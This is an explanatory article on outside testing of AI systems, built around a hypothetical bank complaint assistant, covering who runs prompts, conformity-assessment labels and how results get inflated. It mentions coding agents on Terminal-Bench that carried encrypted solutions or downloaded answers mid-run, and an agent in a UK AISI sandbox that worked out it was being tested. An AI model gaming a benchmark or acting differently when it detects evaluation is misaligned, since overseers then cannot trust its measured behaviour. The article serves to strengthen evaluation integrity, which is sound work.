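# AI testing run by the evaluator or by the customer: confidentiality, access and independence

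## Who takes part in an outside AI test, and who can run it?

In an outside test of an AI system, an organisation that neither built nor operates the system sets the questions and judges the answers. Companies and public bodies commission such tests before they open a system to the public, or when an authority asks them how they know that it works. Either the outside organisation puts the questions to the system, working on the owner's computers or over a remote connection, or the owner does this and sends back the answers. This choice determines who sees the test questions, who sees confidential data and who could influence the result.

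The *evaluator* designs the test and signs the verdict. The *customer* is the organisation whose AI system the evaluator assesses, whether it built that system or bought it. Many customers get the underlying AI model from a *model supplier*. A *supervisor* is a public authority, such as a banking regulator, that oversees the customer and may rely on the verdict. In a 2025 pilot in Singapore, AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit that belongs to the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, brought together 17 customers that had deployed generative-AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms as evaluators. The customers included two banks, Standard Chartered and UOB.

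People in the trade often call the evaluator a "vendor", since it sells a service. The OECD uses "specialist technical testing vendors" for the testing firms in the standing scheme that followed the Singapore pilot. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, "vendor testing" seems to mean testing by hired outsiders. Inside a bank, though, the vendor is usually the company that sold the software, so "the vendor ran the tests" can mean either that an outsider ran them or that the seller tested its own product. "Evaluator" has a second meaning too. AI Verify Foundation uses it for the tool or method that scores an answer, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers "managed third-party evaluators" that are pieces of scoring software. Here, an evaluator is always an organisation that can issue a verdict under its own name.

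### A bank's complaint assistant

A bank, for example, wants an AI assistant to answer customers' complaints. It rents a language model hosted on the supplier's servers and adds written instructions, its complaints policy, a link to customer records and a filter that blocks certain replies. The bank wants an outside assessment to show its supervisor, so it hires an evaluator. The evaluator writes 400 test items, and the assistant answers each one once. The assistant passes if at least 380 answers (95 per cent) are acceptable.

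A test of that size is typical. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks.

The evaluator here tests the whole assistant, of which the supplier's model is only one part. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore's AI safety institute explains the difference with an example close to the bank's: a general-purpose model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. A supervisor cannot learn much about the second kind of error from the supplier's scores on public benchmarks.

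### The steps of a test

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union set out the order of work for outside evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Six steps matter for who controls what.

The evaluator decides what to measure and *writes the items*, the individual questions or tasks, with a scoring rule for each. One of the bank's items might be a message from an account holder who says the bank charged an overdraft fee twice and wants compensation. The rule could require a reply that treats the message as a formal complaint, gives the correct next step and promises no money that the policy does not allow. The customer usually helps with this work. In Singapore the deployers defined the risks that mattered most, and 13 of the 17 projects reported trouble finding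 or generating suitable test data. The evaluator also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen an answer. Researchers call this preregistration, and the network's institutes regard it as best practice.

Next somebody *fixes the configuration*, the exact system under test: model version, instructions, settings, tools, data sources and filters. Small differences in configuration can change a score. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave a Chinese model mathematics problems with a prompt from the model's developer; without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The bank also does not control all of its configuration. Companies that host the same model may run it at different numerical precision or with different limits on the length of text, and a supplier can change these settings without any action by the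 bank.

Then somebody *sends the prompts*. It is good practice to do a few small runs to catch faults before launching the full one. Anyone who adjusts instructions or settings should do so on items that do not count towards the final result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists breaking this rule among the most common and consequential mistakes. A model can also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so the written procedure should state the number of attempts per item.

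*Recording transcripts* means keeping the full inputs and outputs and any tool calls the system makes. The institutes advise evaluators to store these with the model version, the company hosting the model, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They also advise labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, so that later readers can tell which results are final.

*Scoring* turns each answer into a mark. It can be done by people, fixed rules or a second language model that applies a written rubric. Most testers in Singapore used a language model for at least part of the scoring, and most of those had people calibrate its marks. In *reporting*, the last step, the evaluator states its verdict and the scope and limits of what it tested. The bank's report gives a count to compare with 380 and describes the configuration that produced the answers.

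One organisation need not do all six. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint exercises in which the network's institutes tested models together. They distinguish the authority to design a test from control of the systems that run it. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the annotation guide, while Kenya's institute annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. Other institutes ran tests they had not designed, which the paper calls "execution without design". A customer that runs an evaluator's prompts is in much the same position, except that the score it produces is its own.

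### Four arrangements

In a *customer-run* test, the evaluator sends the 400 items to the bank, whose staff put them through the assistant and send back the transcripts. The Singapore pilot had a similar arrangement, in which some testers could keep their software outside the deployer's network if the deployer gave them suitably anonymised inputs, outputs and traces.

The evaluator can instead run the test *on the customer's systems*. At least two deployers in the pilot let the tester into a staging environment, a copy of the application that real users do not use. Testers who wanted to install their own platform inside a deployer's network found this hard in the time available. Singapore AISI expects that sensitive or regulated sectors may still need such on-premises set-ups.

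According to the same institute, most evaluators work *over a remote connection*, through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its comparison this way. The blind-test programme of its parent agency, NIST, which PYMNTS covered in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, also uses an API. The evaluator can see only what the customer makes available through the connection.

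Finally, the customer or the model's maker can *hand the model over*, and the evaluator runs it on its own machines. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. It did not query Z.ai's own service, and it warned that tests run there might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. To keep its copy close to Z.ai's, CAISI used the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores as a check. The bank cannot easily do this, because it rents its model and has no weights to hand over.

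| Step | Customer-run | Evaluator-run on the customer's systems | Evaluator-run over a remote connection | Model handed to the evaluator's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing items | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Fixing the configuration | Customer | Customer; the evaluator can inspect what its accounts open | Customer; the evaluator mostly relies on a description | Evaluator, from the files and settings it receives |
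| Sending prompts | Customer | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Recording transcripts | Customer | Evaluator, on machines that the customer administers | Evaluator for what crosses the connection; customer for internal steps | Evaluator |
| Scoring | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Reporting | Evaluator writes; the contract governs release | Evaluator writes; the contract governs release | Evaluator writes; the contract governs release | Evaluator writes; the contract governs release |

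When the customer rents a hosted model, as the bank does, the model supplier also holds part of the configuration in the first three columns.

Control changes hands only in the three middle rows, which are also where the raw facts are generated. In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, which concerns AI developers, Buck separates generating facts, for example by running a test, from analysing existing evidence, and doubts that the same organisation should do both. Buck also thinks that outsiders should generate only a fairly small share of the facts on which a judgement of risk depends, with the company reporting the rest. If that is right, a customer-run test is not improper in itself. The evaluator writes the questions and marks the answers, but for the steps in between it analyses evidence that the bank has produced.

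### First, second and third party

The usual labels for these relationships are older than the testing of chatbots. They come from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, a service or an organisation meets stated requirements. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), two international standards bodies define the labels by who performs an activity:

- A *first-party* activity is the work of the person or organisation that provides the thing under assessment, or that is itself the thing under assessment.
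- A *second-party* activity is the work of someone with a user interest in it, such as a purchaser.
- A *third-party* activity is the work of someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

When the bank tests its own assistant, the assessment is first-party. When the same staff test a supplier's model before the bank rents it, the assessment is second-party because they are acting for a purchaser. The evaluator is a third party as long as it is independent of the bank and has no interest in the assistant as a user. A supervisor that ran its own test would probably count as a second party, because the standard gives regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as an example of organisations that represent users.

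In this vocabulary, the evaluator becomes a first party if the bank controls it, not merely because the bank pays it, since "party" does not mean party to a contract. An outside body that acts for the provider and under its control does first-party work, and the standard's example is a consultant who carries out internal audits. Other sources use looser categories that obscure this. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit, divides AI assurance into internal work by developers or deployers and external work by professionals under contract, which would make the consultant's work external. The Frontier Model Forum lists the "supplementation" of a developer's own staff by outside experts, who design tests for the developer's internal use, as one function of third-party assessment. If the developer directs that work, it is first-party assessment by the ISO/IEC definition.

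The labels apply to activities, so one project can have more than one. In a customer-run test, the evaluator's item-writing and scoring are third-party activities, while the bank's sending and recording are first-party. The standard allows this, since under its definition of sampling one organisation may select the material and another may collect it. The labels also apply to the final statement that something meets the requirements. SIST's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the Slovenian edition of the same text, calls a first-party statement a "declaration" and a third-party one a "certification", but has no specific name for a second-party statement.

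### Who runs the test and who controls the report

Who sends the prompts is a separate question from who pays for the report and who can edit or withhold it. The evaluator could send all 400 items under a contract that lets the bank suppress a failing result, or the bank could send them under a contract that requires the evaluator to send its report directly to the supervisor. The claim that the evaluator ran the test and the claim that it was free to publish therefore need separate evidence.

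METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to its most capable internal models. This access did not determine what METR could publish. The report opens with a statement that, apart from cases marked in the text, METR withheld no company information that was important to its conclusions. In the Singapore pilot, the organiser, AI Verify Foundation, studied how the deployers and testers worked and did not seek access to the test results.

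## What can go wrong when the customer runs the prompts?

When the bank runs the test, the evaluator can't see what happens between sending 400 complaints and receiving 400 answers. Bank staff might load an old version of the assistant, lose some answers or repeat the run until they like the result, and the evaluator would score whatever came back. Some of these failures are simple mistakes, which professional AI testers make too.

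### Honest mistakes

The bank may test the wrong version of its assistant, or the right version with the wrong settings. Epoch AI, a research group that runs public benchmarks, gives several examples in *Why benchmarking is hard*. When the group ran an open model through an intermediary, one hosting company did not receive the correct setting for how much the model should reason, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A log of the requests might still have looked correct.

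Scores also depend on the harness, the software that feeds a model its tasks and gives it tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects, changing only the harness moved scores by up to 11 per cent for one model and 15 per cent for another. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers varied only the computing resources available to a coding agent, and scores under the tightest and most generous set-ups differed by 6 percentage points. Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected more than 100,000 published results for *Evaluation Cards* (2026). Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases.

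An honest mistake in the settings can affect a ranking. Terminal-Bench is a public test in which companies run their own coding agents on a fixed set of tasks and submit the results. In September 2025 OpenBlock Labs submitted what looked like the top score. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had given its agent 30 minutes per task, although most tasks allow five. The organisers believed that the company had acted in good faith, and it took first place again after rerunning the test with the correct limits.

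Test items also go missing when programs crash or connections time out, and the tester reports results only for the rest. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives totals of 489 problems for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 484 for Epoch AI's own runs.

For the bank, the effect of missing answers depends on how the evaluator worded the pass mark. An assistant with 372 acceptable answers out of 400 scores 93 per cent and fails. If nine of its 28 bad answers go missing, it scores 372 out of 391, or 95.1 per cent. It then passes if the mark is 95 per cent of the answers received, but still fails if the mark is 380 acceptable answers. The missing answers may not be random, since a long and tangled complaint is probably both more likely to time out and harder to answer well.

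Truncated answers usually lower the customer's score. Epoch AI found hosting companies that returned empty or cut-off replies, and some that enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. If the bank's assistant is cut off before it names the next step, the reply fails the scoring rule.

Even a customer with no wish to cheat will tend to fix the mistakes that lower its score and keep the ones that raise it, so mistakes like these do not cancel out. A customer with a disappointing score will look for the cause, find the cut-off replies and run the test again, but few people investigate an unexpectedly good score as thoroughly. Anthropic's engineers, for example, started looking into computing resources because their scores did not match the public leaderboard and up to 6 per cent of tasks were failing for technical reasons.

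### Tuning, selection and substitution

Tuning on the test items can also happen without bad intent. Suppose that bank staff read the item about the double overdraft fee, notice that the assistant promises a refund, and add a line to its instructions. The assistant is now better, but the 400 items no longer measure how it handles complaints that nobody at the bank has seen. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for first experiments and 70 to 80 per cent for adjustments, and keeping the other 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final scoring. If the bank holds all 400 items and its staff also maintain the assistant, this split depends on the bank's self-restraint, unless the evaluator keeps the final items sealed.

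Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* describes cruder cases. OpenBlock's agent contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. The organisers removed it, and the company apologised publicly. QuantFlow uploaded the test files for each task together with its agent, which the company said was an accident. ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet during the run and copied them into its instructions.

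Since answers vary between attempts, a customer can also run the whole set several times and return only the best file, in which every answer is genuine.

A special configuration is one that the customer uses only for the test. The bank could pay for longer reasoning, or tighten the filter so that the assistant passes every doubtful complaint to a human colleague. In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Willison (2025) reprinted a statement in which the ranking's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like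 me what to do*.

The tested system can differ from the released one even when nobody intends to deceive, because products change. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI's public o3 model was not the o3-preview that ARC Prize had tested on its reasoning benchmark in December 2024. The Decoder reported that, at low computing effort, the preview had scored 76 per cent and the public model 41 per cent. ARC Prize ran its own test and Chatbot Arena collected its own votes, so having somebody other than the customer send the prompts does not remove this problem.

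Finally, the customer's staff can edit the answers, for example by deleting a sentence that promises a refund or rewriting the reply. None of the cases above involved rewritten answers, and this is the only method that nobody could mistake for ordinary practice. The bank would be falsifying a record on which its supervisor may rely, so being discovered would harm it far more than failing the test.

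### What the returned file shows

How much of this the evaluator can detect depends on what the file contains. Published results are a poor model for that file, because Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of them lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the run, such as the prompt template or the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same test, the developers had given none of these details and the outsiders had given 16.6 per cent of them. An evaluator can require more detail by contract, but it still receives only what the customer recorded.

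| What happened | What the evaluator can see in the returned file |
|---|---|
| Wrong version or settings | The version and settings, if the customer recorded them; a hosting company may still have ignored a setting |
| Dropped items | Gaps in the item numbers, without the reason |
| Truncated answers | Empty replies, or text that breaks off |
| Tuning on the test items | Nothing in the answers; new wording in the assistant's instructions, if the file includes them and the evaluator has an older copy |
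| Best of several runs | Nothing, unless run numbers or times point to earlier attempts |
| Special configuration | Nothing, unless the evaluator can compare it with the system in daily use |
| Edited answers | Nothing in a plain text file; perhaps a mismatch with recorded answer lengths or the model supplier's logs |

Terminal-Bench responded to its cases by requiring full transcripts of all successful attempts and having an AI judge review them. This should catch an agent that downloads a solution during a task, but it would not catch a company that ran the test ten times and submitted the best run.

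### The best of ten runs

Suppose the bank's assistant gives an acceptable answer to 93 per cent of complaints in the long run, so it should fail a test with a 95 per cent pass mark. On 400 complaints drawn at random from a large stock, it will give 372 good answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.93 × 0.07), or 5.1. It needs 380 to pass, and the exact binomial probability of reaching that is 6.6 per cent, so the assistant will pass a single, honestly conducted run about one time in fifteen.

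Now let the bank make *k* runs, each on 400 fresh items, and return only the best. If *p* is the chance that a single run reaches the mark, all *k* runs miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one reaches it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.066, an assistant that should fail has a 29 per cent chance of producing at least one passing file in five runs, 49 per cent in ten and 74 per cent in twenty.

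A bank that receives a single set of 400 items can only repeat the same questions, and its scores will generally vary less between runs than they would with fresh items. If *p_i* is the chance that the assistant answers item *i* acceptably, and the answers are independent, the variance of the total score (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of *p_i*(1 − *p_i*) over all the items. An item that always passes or always fails adds nothing, while one that passes half the time adds 0.25, the maximum. If every item had the same 93 per cent chance, the variance would be about 26, the same as with fresh items. Any difference in difficulty between items reduces the variance if the average chance stays at 93 per cent. If the assistant always answers the same way, every *p_i* is 0 or 1, the variance is zero, and ten runs produce the same score ten times.

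The reduction can be large. If 360 of the bank's items always pass, 16 always fail and 24 pass half the time, the average score is still 372, but the variance falls from 26 to 6. A single run then has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of reaching 380, and the best of ten runs has a less than 1 per cent chance.

Real systems seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and runs still differed at temperature zero. One agent averaged 63.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Using fresh tasks for each run would have given a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so keeping the tasks fixed halved the spread. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one model on 32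 coding scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Both studies used long tasks, in which a small early difference can lead an agent to take a different approach. The bank's assistant writes short replies, so its results may vary less.

Choosing the best answer to each item raises the score far more than choosing the best run. With the 24 coin-flip items above, a bank that tries each item three times and keeps the best reply can expect 381 good answers, and with ten tries it will almost certainly have 384. Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same effect with a different agent, which solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on the first attempt and 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts. The bank's staff would have to recognise a good answer without the evaluator's help, but a rule such as "promise no money that the policy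 does not allow" is not hard to apply.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena provides evidence that companies select among results when they can. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site calculates each model's score statistically from these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased models privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. In the run-up to Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main ranking and Google had ten, while academic laboratories had none.

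The site, not the companies, put the questions to the models. But the companies could see several results and keep most of them hidden, which a customer that runs the prompts itself can always do.

Singh and colleagues used a simulation and an experiment to estimate the gain from picking the highest-scoring variant. The simulation generated scores averaging 1,200 points for a family of variants and recorded the highest. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. In the experiment, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

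LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. They estimated that private testing was worth about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. They also said that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that the rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to every provider, and that helping a company find its best model was a good thing. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, as several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

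Both sides accept that picking the best of several scores inflates the result at first. The size of the effect depends on how much the variants differ and how many votes each receives. The operators' point about overlapping margins of error does not help them much, because a company that picks the highest score benefits from luck within those margins. Their point about new votes is better, because a lucky score drifts back towards the truth as more people vote after the model's release. But the bank's evaluator gets one file, with no later data to correct a lucky score.

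Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows providers to test several private variants. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. A provider that lists a model shortly before its public launch must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

Private testing also gave companies data they could train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's conversation data in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge and does not represent the live ranking. LMArena may well be right about the ranking, but the bank's 400 items are also a fixed set, so training on similar data could raise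 scores there too.

### The case for letting the customer run the test

An outside evaluator who tries to rebuild the bank's assistant, with its filter and its live link to customer records, may end up testing a different system. Epoch AI says that reproducing known scores through other companies' hosting services is laborious and costly, and Anthropic points out that a model provider can reserve hardware for its tests, which outside evaluators cannot easily do. The bank's staff already have the accounts, the access rights and a working system. If they run the prompts, the evaluator needs no log-in, the bank does not have to open its network to an outsider, and test cases based on real customers stay inside the bank. For a small project of a few hundred prompts, this can save much of the cost.

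The customer does not always want a high score. A company deciding whether to trust a supplier's product has good reason to be strict, because it will suffer if the product is bad.

A medical example from before the current generation of language models shows this. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Healthcare IT News). Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against University of Michigan records of 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

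The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen stay with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The supplier and the hospital had used different scoring rules. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The hospital's testers also made a mistake. *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected the number of patients staff would have to assess for each case of sepsis from 15 to 8. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, other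 outside checks of the same model produced values from 0.47 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Each site analysed its own patients and shared no patient data with the others. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the old model at every site and roughly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's internal tests. But at an alert threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across the sites. The researchers advised every hospital to validate the model itself.

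Michigan's patients and staff would have borne the missed cases and false alarms. The bank has a similar reason to be strict while it is deciding whether to rent a supplier's model. Its interest changes once it has built the assistant and needs a report for its supervisor, because a failing score then counts against the bank. Even a buyer with good reason to be strict may not test at all. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without any validation of their own.

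## What changes when the evaluator runs the tests?

If the evaluator sends the 400 complaints itself, it receives the assistant's replies directly, so bank staff can't rerun the set to get a better score or edit the replies. But the bank has to give an outsider access to its systems. The bank still chooses which version of the assistant the evaluator tests, and this causes most of the remaining problems.

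### From opening the accounts to closing them

The work starts with a contract much like the one for a penetration test, in which a company hires people to try to break into its network. Such contracts usually name the targets, the off-limits systems, the credentials and the conditions for stopping, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the security news site SC Media. They also require the tester to report any production data it comes across, which for the bank means real customers' records.

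When the evaluator runs the tests, the bank opens accounts for the evaluator's staff. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out controls for this kind of access, drawn up with the help of 39 experts. Google supported the work, which covers closed frontier models rather than banking software, though Cuthbert heads cyber security research at the Santander banking group. The advice applies fairly well to the bank. Each account should give access only to what the task requires, logging in should take more than a password, and credentials should expire automatically. For example, a tester's account might be able to write to the assistant and read its replies, but not search customer records.

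The next choice is whether to test the live assistant or a copy. A test complaint on the live system creates a real case that staff have to handle, and the reply may contain a real customer's details, so the bank will probably offer a copy. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users would, with the same tools and filters and any memory of earlier conversations. The copy should also be isolated so that tests cannot affect connected services. For example, if the assistant can send letters, the copy needs a stand-in for the mailing system that accepts letters without sending them.

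The copy also needs invented customers. The item about the double overdraft fee, for example, works only if the assistant can look up an account and find two fees on it. If bank staff create that account from the evaluator's list, they can guess the question. The evaluator can instead write the records itself and load them just before the run, or ask for several thousand varied accounts and use only some of them.

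For each complaint, the evaluator's script opens a new conversation, sends the complaint, and saves the reply with the time and any version number the system returns. The bank keeps its own log of the session for security reasons, and somebody has to explain any differences between the two logs.

When the run ends, the bank closes the accounts. Hurel and colleagues recommend a checklist for this and a search for dormant evaluation accounts, because they list access that outlasts its purpose as a risk. They also recommend clauses that require the evaluator to destroy data. But an evaluator can't defend its verdict after destroying its transcripts, so the contract should specify what it may keep and for how long. This is easier to agree on when the customers are invented, because the transcripts contain nobody's personal details.

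### Which failures remain

| Failure | When the evaluator sends the prompts on the bank's systems |
|---|---|
| Wrong version or settings | Still possible; the evaluator can check only the settings that its account opens |
| Dropped items | The evaluator sees each failed request and can send it again |
| Truncated answers | Still possible, but likely to appear in a trial run |
| Tuning on the test items | Not possible before the first run if the items stay sealed; possible before a repeat, because the bank's logs now contain them |
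| Best of several runs | Not possible for the bank |
| Special configuration | Still possible |
| Edited answers | Not possible once the evaluator has saved the reply on its own machines |

The last row depends on where the evaluator saves its record. If its staff work on a bank computer and collect the transcripts at the end of the week, the bank's administrators could change them before then. The evaluator can avoid this by copying each reply off the computer as it arrives.

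The evaluator can also make mistakes. OpenAI warns in its guidance for outside evaluations that a standard harness, though useful for comparing systems under the same conditions, can understate what a system can do if the harness lacks features the task needs. For instance, an evaluator whose script opens a new conversation for every message would not see how well the bank's assistant does by the third exchange.

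The most serious remaining problem is a special configuration, because the bank can easily recognize the evaluator's requests. The accounts belong to the evaluator, the requests may come from its network address, and 400 opening complaints in one afternoon do not look like ordinary traffic. One routing rule could send those accounts to a special version. Companies often try out changes on some of their users, so the bank's own engineers might not find such a rule odd.

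The system under test may recognise the evaluator too. In April 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported on an open-source AI agent it had run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. That agent could explore the machine it ran on. The bank's assistant sees little more than the complaint and the customer's record, but a customer who joined yesterday and has only one transaction might be enough to suggest that it is being tested.

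The customer can also limit the number of requests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question to AI companies about the limits they place on outside evaluators' queries before release, with no limits as one possible answer. Suppose the bank allows 50 requests a day. One pass through the 400 complaints then takes eight days, and five passes, which would show how much the answers vary between attempts, take 40. With two weeks of access, the evaluator can complete only one pass and cannot measure the variation. Limits can also affect an agent's score. UK AISI has found that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured ability.

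Most differences between a test copy and the live system are probably innocent. The copy may be a release behind. It may hold two thousand tidy invented accounts, while the live assistant searches decades of records with duplicate names and half-finished cases. Nobody else is using the copy, so it answers quickly and rarely times out. The tidy accounts and the lack of other users would tend to make the copy look better than the live system, and the bank would have no particular reason to notice.

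### Testing as an ordinary customer

The evaluator can counter this by doing some of its testing without revealing who it is. Its staff, or people it recruits, can write to the live assistant from ordinary accounts. The contract has to permit this, and a senior person at the bank has to know about it, or staff will spend time on the testers' complaints, thinking they are real.

Only some test items work this way. If a recruit complains about a double overdraft fee that never occurred, the bank will correctly reply that it can find no such fee, but the test won't show how it handles a real one. Questions about the complaints procedure, or about what the bank will compensate in principle, are easier to send because they do not depend on the customer's record.

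A hundred such messages can give a rough but useful check. Suppose that the test copy gives acceptable answers 96 per cent of the time, and that the evaluator asks for an explanation if nine or more of 100 live replies to similar questions are bad. If the live assistant is just as good, the binomial distribution gives a 1.9 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the live assistant gives acceptable answers only 90 per cent of the time, the check has a 32 per cent chance of missing the difference. That makes it a poor basis for clearing a bank, but the risk of being caught may deter a bank from preparing a special version for the test.

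The contract can also set a period, such as three months, and let the evaluator pick the day. A bank that doesn't know the test date has to keep its special version running for the whole period or do without one.

Both measures conflict with the security advice. Hurel and colleagues recommend narrow, time-limited access for a defined task, with session logs and reviews of query patterns, all of which make an evaluator easier to recognise. The bank can sensibly use labelled, closely watched accounts for the test copy, along with a few unlabelled accounts that can do only what any customer can do. The unlabelled accounts add no new risk to the bank's network.

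The evaluator can also compare its run with the live logs for the same week. It can do this without reading customers' messages, using only summary data such as the model version, the length of replies, the share of messages that the filter blocked and the share that the assistant passed to a human colleague. If the assistant passed on 30 per cent of the test complaints and 5 per cent of the live ones, the evaluator tested something other than the live assistant. The bank produces these logs, so they are weaker evidence than messages that the evaluator sent itself. But a bank that wanted to deceive the evaluator would have to falsify two sets of records and make them agree.

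### When the model goes to the evaluator

A customer that sends its model away for testing loses all control of the test environment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme of this kind in July 2026. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral host between data providers and model providers. Each data provider contributes a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests on all the datasets in a sealed-off environment.

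According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a submitted model has to fit a set interface so that every model receives the same data and scoring. Model providers never see the "blind" test data and cannot train on it. Keeping the data blind depends on where the model runs, because a model running on its maker's servers would reveal each question to the maker. NIST protects both models and data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

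According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the programme started with three tests and results from a single model. One test has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public-safety events in images. In all three, the model receives text and images and answers in text. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks in four phases, but for now it accepts very few new tests and models.

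NIST publishes every AITE result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. Its leaderboard gives the dataset, the task, the scores and their uncertainty. A participant therefore cannot enter ten variants and show only the best, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks, because the leaderboard covers few datasets and tasks so far. It also says that a result is not an endorsement of a product, so a company that advertised its score as US government approval would be misusing it.

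The bank rents its model, so it has no model of its own to submit. The evaluator could rent the same model from the supplier and load the bank's instructions, complaints policy and filter settings. But somebody would still have to simulate the software the assistant uses to look up customer records, including that software's errors and delays. Sending the real records would give an outsider the confidential data of everyone who has complained.

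The bank might do better as a data provider. If it contributed invented or carefully anonymised complaints with a marking scheme, it would learn how leading models handle them without running a test itself. It could use the results to decide which model to rent, though the assistant built on that model would still need its own test.

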